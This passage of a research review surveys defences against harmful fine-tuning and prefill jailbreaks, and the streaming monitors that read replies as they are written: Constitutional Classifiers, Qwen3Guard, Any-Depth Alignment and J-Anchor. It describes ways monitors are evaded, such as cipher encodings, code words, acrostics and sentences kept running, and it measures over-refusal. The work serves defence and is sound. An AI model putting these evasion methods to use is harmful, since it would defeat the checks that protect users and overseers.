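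| Initial probability of refusing | Requests | Began with a refusal, then became harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 replies, 83 (75%) opened with a refusal and later became harmful. Even when the model was at least 90% likely to refuse at first, more than two thirds of its replies ended this way.

Qi and colleagues found nearly the reverse with a base model, which rarely gave harmful answers when its response was started with a refusal. An opening refusal normally makes a safe continuation likely because text that begins with a refusal usually continues safely. Harmful fine-tuning can evidently break that connection. It can also leave the opening largely intact, whereas Qi and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning changed Llama 2 most at the first few tokens. Where in a response safety fails may therefore depend on the fine-tuning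 data as well as the original safety training.

The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In a related experiment on three models, probes on the late layers ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time, although attacks on the same models succeeded at least 96% of the time. As in the prefill studies, the models did not always refuse requests that probes could identify as harmful, and here they could give an unsafe reply even after starting with a refusal.

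Tian and colleagues don't report where in the replies the harmful text began. A lapse would be easy to start in a new sentence, with a phrase such as "That said". If lapses cluster after full stops, that would support the view that sentence ends make any change of direction easier, rather than prompting the model to check its text for harm.

To prevent lapses, Tian and colleagues add two terms to the loss during fine-tuning:

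$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}.$$

On eight fixed harmful requests, the first added term keeps the model's predictions for the opening token close to those it made before fine-tuning. The second trains the model on every token of a standard two-sentence refusal to those requests. Across five models and three sets of harmful programming requests, the average attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 23.05% with both terms and 95.08% with neither. Using both worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test set, which is good evidence that protecting the opening alone is not enough.

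This training starts every refusal at the first token, so it doesn't teach a model to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. Lapses still matter for methods that teach this, because many tests search for a refusal phrase and ignore what follows. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the deeply aligned Gemma model come from such a search. If some of those refusals later lapsed, the true protection at 500 tokens would be lower than the reported 47% to 61%. There is no direct evidence that they did, but a judge that reads the whole continuation could check.

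### The cost of more chances to stop

A model that can stop at any token also has more chances to stop by mistake. Suppose it has a probability $\varepsilon$ of wrongly refusing at each point where it could stop. Over $n$ independent points, the chance of at least one false correction is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would contain a false refusal about 9.5% of the time. An answer of that length has about 50 sentences, so if the model could stop only at the end of a sentence, the rate would fall to about 0.5%. Real errors are not independent, since a model that handles one sentence of a chemistry lesson correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too. But the calculation shows why a model that can stop anywhere needs a very low error rate at each token.

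The measured side effects of Qi and colleagues' method have mostly been small so far. Their trained Llama 2 model won 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on general instructions, down from 51.8%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of mathematics and programming, the deeply aligned Gemma model never refused. On XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words, it refused 12.8%, slightly fewer than the ordinary model's 14.0%. Zhang and colleagues report more over-refusal in Llama 2, the only other model with this training that they tested, and say that refusal rates on harmless requests often reached double digits.

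These tests may miss many false corrections. Mathematics problems rarely contain anything that resembles harm, and XSTest mainly checks whether a model refuses a question from the start. A model is most likely to stop by mistake partway through a long, legitimate answer that covers sensitive material, such as a history of chemical warfare or an explanation of how a computer virus spreads. A more demanding test would prefill the first few hundred tokens of such answers and count how often the model stops.

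Other forms of safety training have more clearly increased refusals of harmless questions. When trained with the reward for correct labels, Ma and colleagues' Llama model refused 20.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 10.0%, and their Qwen3 model refused 26.4%, up from 7.2%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a stricter decision policy. Because the models make that decision before replying, the figures are little help in judging how much usefulness a model loses by learning to stop mid-response. They do show that a model can become much safer against attacks while becoming noticeably less useful.

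The damage from a false correction also depends on what the model does next. A mistaken refusal leaves the user with a partial answer and an apology, while after a mistaken reset the model could in principle write the harmless answer again, with some delay. But if every reset in training leads to a refusal, the model will probably learn to refuse after mistaken resets too. Training examples in which a reset leads to a complete, harmless answer could reduce this damage.

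## How often should an added safety check read the output?

The best-tested system so far runs a lightweight check at every token and consults a slower, more accurate one before it stops a reply. Checking less often causes fewer false alarms but lets more harmful text through. These checks, called streaming monitors, read a reply as the model writes it. They don't have to finish the sentence or write a refusal, so they can stop a reply mid-phrase, where it would be hard for the model itself to change what it is saying.

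### Delay and false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks a harmless 500-token reply and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging it at each check. As with a model's own false corrections, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ independent checks is $1 - 0.999^n$. The table assumes an average of 20 tokens per sentence.

| When the monitor checks | Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm | Longest stretch that can pass unread |
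|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 500 | 39% | 1 token |
| Every sentence end | 25 | 2.5% | No limit |
| Every 25 tokens | 20 | 2.0% | 25 tokens |
| Every 100 tokens | 5 | 0.5% | 100 tokens |
| After the whole reply | 1 | 0.1% | 500 tokens |

Consecutive checks read almost the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so they are not independent. In the extreme case, all 500 checks agree and the false alarm rate is 0.1%, the same as for a single check. The rate for checks at every token could therefore be between 0.1% and the 39% expected if the checks were independent, and developers have to measure it on whole conversations.

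Developers can also choose a false-alarm rate and set the monitor's threshold to meet it. To keep false alarms at 0.1% of replies with 500 independent checks, the rate per check would have to be about one in 500,000. A threshold that strict could make the monitor miss more harmful replies. Correlation between checks also makes frequent checking less useful, since a monitor that misses the harm at one token will often miss it at the next.

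Sentence ends are a natural place to check because the monitor can judge a complete statement. But the monitor reads nothing until a sentence ends, so Kim and colleagues' instruction to keep a sentence going would defeat it, and a long block of code could do so by accident. The simplest remedy is to have the monitor also check whenever 50 tokens have passed without a sentence end.

A check that reads the finished reply has the most context, but the provider must either delay the reply or show text it may have to withdraw. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that withdrawing a harmful answer doesn't help if the user has already read it.

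Most published accuracy figures give little information about this delay. For example, *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a streaming monitor, counts a reply as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time, so a monitor that stops a harmful answer at token 5 gets the same score as one that stops it at token 499.

### Training with labels for whole replies

Most training data label a whole reply as harmful or harmless, but a streaming monitor has to judge unfinished replies. Some developers apply a monitor trained on complete replies to partial text. According to Li and colleagues, such monitors tend to stop harmful replies late, because they judge better when they have more of the reply.

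Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, instead trained a monitor to predict the label of the whole reply from every partial version of it. The monitor is a language model with an extra output that gives a harmfulness score at each token. For a reply $t_{1:T}$ with label $y$ (1 if harmful, 0 if not), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

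One term of the training loss penalises the monitor at every token for a prediction that disagrees with the final label. The other term trains the monitor on ordinary next-token prediction, which helps prevent overfitting. Because the monitor predicts how the reply will turn out, it can stop a reply before the harmful part begins.

Once the monitor has stopped a reply, a lower score later can't undo the decision. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted the prediction at each token to be the highest score so far. But this trains the monitor only on the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. So they started training with each token's own score and gradually moved to the maximum.

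Predicting the final label has a drawback when harmful and harmless replies begin in the same way. Imagine two replies that open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, after which only one becomes harmful. The loss pushes the monitor to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful, even though nothing in it is. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed this in a probe that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. They multiplied the loss at each token by a weight,

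$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over 16 tokens and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A token with a score of −4 gets about 3,000 times less weight than one with a score of 4. The probe can therefore call the shared paragraph harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless reply, most of the penalty falls on the tokens that look most alarming, which are the ones that would wrongly stop it.

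Averaging the scores prevents a single odd token from stopping a reply, but it also delays detection. If the scores jump from −4 to 2 when the harm begins, the 16-token average becomes positive only at the eleventh harmful token. After training, Cunningham and colleagues switched to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, mainly because it is simpler to compute.

Another approach is to estimate where the harm starts. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba had several models continue an unsafe reply from each of its tokens. A version of the monitor that reads whole replies then judged the continuations. If it judged at least 85% of a token's continuations unsafe or controversial, that token was a candidate for the start of the harm.

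This test alone can put the start of the harm too early, because models may continue a reply harmfully regardless of its latest token. The team therefore asked another model to judge only the text written so far. They marked the harm as starting at the first token where both tests indicate harm, and gave every later token the label of the whole reply.

Li and colleagues used grammar to label tokens in their dataset of 29,000 replies. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers labelled the nouns, verbs, adjectives and similar words in those sentences as harmful and words such as "of" and "the" as harmless. These labels are crude, since a noun such as "water" becomes harmful whenever it appears in a harmful sentence. To compensate, the researchers also trained the monitor on each reply's overall label and penalised it for classifying a reply as harmful without flagging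 any of its tokens.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on data generated from a constitution, here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier read the user's message, and the other read the reply at every token. Their prototype resisted more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

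A later version focused on chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public trial in which one team found a universal jailbreak. Several successful attacks used ciphers and other encodings to get past the classifier that read the replies.

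In one comparison, Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers on a sample of requests from the prototype test. Most of the protection came from the input classifier, which checks the request before the reply begins. It reduced attack success from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier is still important for requests that look harmless until the model answers them.

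Software can also add delay after the classifier flags a reply. Because of an error in the prototype's deployment, users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. One report had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers found this error. Checking more often would not have prevented this delay.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. A reply that uses "food flavouring" as a code word for a chemical can look harmless without the instruction that set up the code. The exchange classifier was safer but used 50% more compute than the two it replaced.

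To reduce computation, the final system uses a small probe to read every token and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate, more demanding classifier. It then combines both scores to decide whether to stop the reply. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually adds some computation instead of interrupting the user. In the 500-token example, if 39% of harmless replies triggered the probe and the classifier wrongly confirmed 0.1% of those, the system would stop only about 0.04% of harmless replies.

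The probe takes little extra computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

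| System | Cost relative to the earlier pair | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

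The final system uses far less compute. The improvement in safety is less certain, because the system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, and chance alone could easily make one system look better than another. The new design also doesn't account for most of the drop in refusal rate that the researchers highlight, from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05% in the final system. In their own comparison, the earlier pair of classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

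When the final system ran on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second classifier. Fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges ended in a refusal, so the second classifier cleared nearly everything the probe had flagged.

These results don't show how much harmful text an attacker received before the system stopped a reply. In their tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even near the end of a detailed answer. They note that this may underestimate attack success.

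The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the subject. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block more harmless requests than on earlier models so it could be more confident of catching harmful ones.

### How quickly monitors detect harm

A test of Qwen3Guard's streaming version measured delay directly. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 replies. In about 86% of them, the first token the monitor flagged was in that sentence. This is about as fast as checking at the end of every sentence, and sometimes faster, but the figure doesn't show how many tokens of the sentence had already passed. In the other 14%, the monitor flagged the wrong sentence or none.

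The monitor took longer to detect harm when the text included the model's reasoning, which is less orderly than a finished answer. It detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such examples. This delay matters wherever users can read the reasoning.

To avoid false alarms, Qwen3Guard flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, which delays the flag by one token. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this rule would reduce the false alarm rate for a 500-token reply from 39% to about 0.05%. The real benefit is probably much smaller, because an error at one token makes an error at the next more likely.

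The streaming monitor is slightly less accurate than the version that reads the whole reply. On English replies, the 4-billion-parameter streaming monitor had an average F1 score of 81.8 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for its whole-reply counterpart. The F1 score reflects both missed harm and false alarms.

Streaming also avoids a lot of rereading. The Qwen team compared it with rerunning the whole-reply monitor from the first token every 32 tokens. For a 512-token reply, that monitor would read 4,352 tokens, 8.5 times the length of the reply. For 4,096 tokens, the ratio would be about 65. However, a monitor that stores its earlier computations doesn't have to reread the text, so frequent checks don't always require this much computation.

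Li and colleagues' monitor stops a reply after counting $k$ harmful tokens, a number the provider chooses. A higher $k$ causes fewer false alarms but makes the monitor slower and more likely to miss harm. They report that it scores above 0.95 out of 1 after reading 18% of a reply on average. Harmful replies in their data average about 416 words, so 18% would be roughly 75 words.

The request may explain some of that speed. About 99% of the harmful replies in the dataset answered harmful requests, compared with 37% of the harmless ones. A monitor that looked only at whether the request was harmful would classify about 79% of the replies correctly without reading them. The reported score is clearly better than that, but detection could take longer when a harmful reply follows an innocent-looking request.

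A provider can also hold back the most recent tokens, so that harm the monitor catches within this buffer never reaches the user, even if detection is slightly late. The Qwen team tested this with a system called CARE, which keeps a 40-token buffer. If the monitor finds harm, CARE goes back and has the model write a safer continuation, up to five times. With Qwen3 4B answering without reasoning, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

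### Asking the model again

The monitors above learn what counts as harmful from new training data. Any-Depth Alignment, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, instead relies on the model's existing safety training. At intervals, for example every 100 tokens, it makes a temporary copy of the unfinished reply and adds a fresh assistant header to the copy, because the header is where models have learned to refuse.

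One version lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the header. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues. The other version applies a probe to the model's internal state at the header, without generating any text.

Both versions worked well on Gemma 2 9B after a 500-token harmful prefill. The model almost never refused without them. Across four test sets, it refused 79.2% to 93.6% of requests with the version that writes a continuation, and 99.7% to 100% with the probe version.

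The gap was larger for attacks that change only the prompt. With a check every 25 tokens, four such attacks on a Ministral model succeeded on average 60% of the time against the continuation version and 2% of the time against the probe. The probe could detect the harm at the header even when the model didn't go on to refuse. As with other monitors, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if any check caught it, so these rates don't measure how much harmful text the model wrote before a check caught it.

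Writing a continuation takes more compute than using a probe. Generating 20 extra tokens at every check increases the text the model generates by up to 20% if the checks are 100 tokens apart, and by up to 80% if they are 25 tokens apart. The probe version takes about as much compute as generating one more token per check. Zhang and colleagues measured a constant delay of about 25 milliseconds, compared with nearly 500 milliseconds for a separate monitor that reads a 10,000-token reply from the start.

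### Correcting the model at every token

Yang and colleagues used a method called J-Anchor to restore the refusal signal during and after a prefill. Just before the reply begins, J-Anchor measures the strength of two signals in the model, one for harm and one for refusal. If either is strong enough, it sets a target for the refusal signal and corrects any shortfall from then on.

J-Anchor can act at every token but decides only once whether a request needs correction. A 500-token reply therefore has one main opportunity for a false alarm instead of 500. However, if a request seems harmless at the start, J-Anchor won't correct the reply, whatever the model writes later. The acrostic that hid the word "bomb" from Claude 3.5 Haiku might get past such a test, because the model barely detected the harm until it had restated the request in its own words.

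Yang and colleagues compared J-Anchor with their own runs of Any-Depth Alignment. Each cell gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT after a 500-token prefill, followed by the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model refused without a prefill.

| Model | No defence | Header and continuation | Header and probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% / 7.6% | 6.4% / 40.8% | 0.3% / 8.4% | 0.3% / 7.6% |
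| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% / 12.0% | 0.3% / 37.6% | 8.9% / 60.4% | 0.0% / 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% / 6.0% | 0.0% / 48.0% | 1.3% / 40.8% | 0.0% / 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% / 4.0% | 14.7% / 25.6% | 0.0% / 21.2% | 11.5% / 5.6% |

All three defences stop most of the attacks. In these tests, J-Anchor refuses far fewer harmless questions than the continuation version. The probe version matches J-Anchor on Llama but refuses far more harmless questions on the other models.

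### Why the over-refusal figures disagree

Zhang and colleagues report much lower over-refusal for their own method than Yang and colleagues found. On XSTest with Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues report rates of 6.2% for the continuation version and 0.4% for the probe. Yang and colleagues measured 38% to 48% for the continuation version on their three main models, compared with 6% to 12% without a defence.

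Part of the gap comes from what the two groups counted. Zhang and colleagues counted the cases in which a check raised an alarm, whereas Yang and colleagues classified the final replies. The undefended Gemma model refused 14.0% of the harmless questions. Added checks can stop a reply but can't undo a refusal, so the defended model should also refuse at least 14.0%. The lower figures must therefore leave out some of the model's own refusals. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, a user of the continuation version could see between 14.0% and 20.2% of harmless questions refused or their replies stopped.

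Yang and colleagues also used a different setup. They checked every 25 tokens and searched the continuations for a longer list of refusal phrases on harmless questions than on harmful ones. Because the longer list could only add alarms, using it for harmless questions alone made the method look more prone to over-refusal without giving it the same chance to stop more attacks.

Measured over-refusal also depended heavily on the judge. When Yang and colleagues used another language model to judge the replies, over-refusal for the continuation version fell to between 11.6% and 20.4% across the four models. That was still 5 to 16 percentage points higher than without a defence under the same judge. The continuation version therefore probably causes noticeable over-refusal, but how much is uncertain.

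The probe results depend even more on the judge. With the second judge, over-refusal fell from 60.4% to 12.8% on Gemma 4 and from 40.8% to 4.8% on Qwen3.5. That judge may have been too lenient, since it was instructed not to count a reply as a refusal if the model "genuinely attempted to help", which could include an answer that a check cut off halfway. Yang and colleagues also had to train their own probes for these two models because no published ones existed, and those probes may have been worse than the originals.

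A fair comparison would run both methods on the same models with the same interval and phrase list, and count every harmless answer that does not reach its natural end. It should include long answers, because a periodic check has relatively few chances to make a mistake on XSTest's short questions.

### Who can remove the checks?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove all of these checks without retraining the model. They can leave out the separate monitor, stop the software from inserting headers or switch off J-Anchor's corrections. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method is most realistic where an operator controls the software that runs the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still use the checks, because its customers don't control that software.

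A company that builds on another provider's model usually can't read the model's activations, so it can't use the probe version or J-Anchor. Zhang and colleagues got the continuation version to work on Claude Sonnet 4 by adding another model turn after the harmful text, which brought refusals back to at least 90% at every depth they tested. But that method requires prefill, which newer Claude models no longer allow.

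Some providers let customers fine-tune a model but keep control of the software around it. Customers can't delete the checks in that software, but they might weaken them by changing the model the checks read. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on ordinary instructions for 1,000 steps, and the probe version still refused more than 99% of requests after a 100-token prefill. It held up less well against disguised prompts. One attack that generates fluent jailbreak prompts succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% after 500 steps. A provider that relies on such a probe would need to retest it on each fine-tuned model, with prompt attacks as well as prefills.
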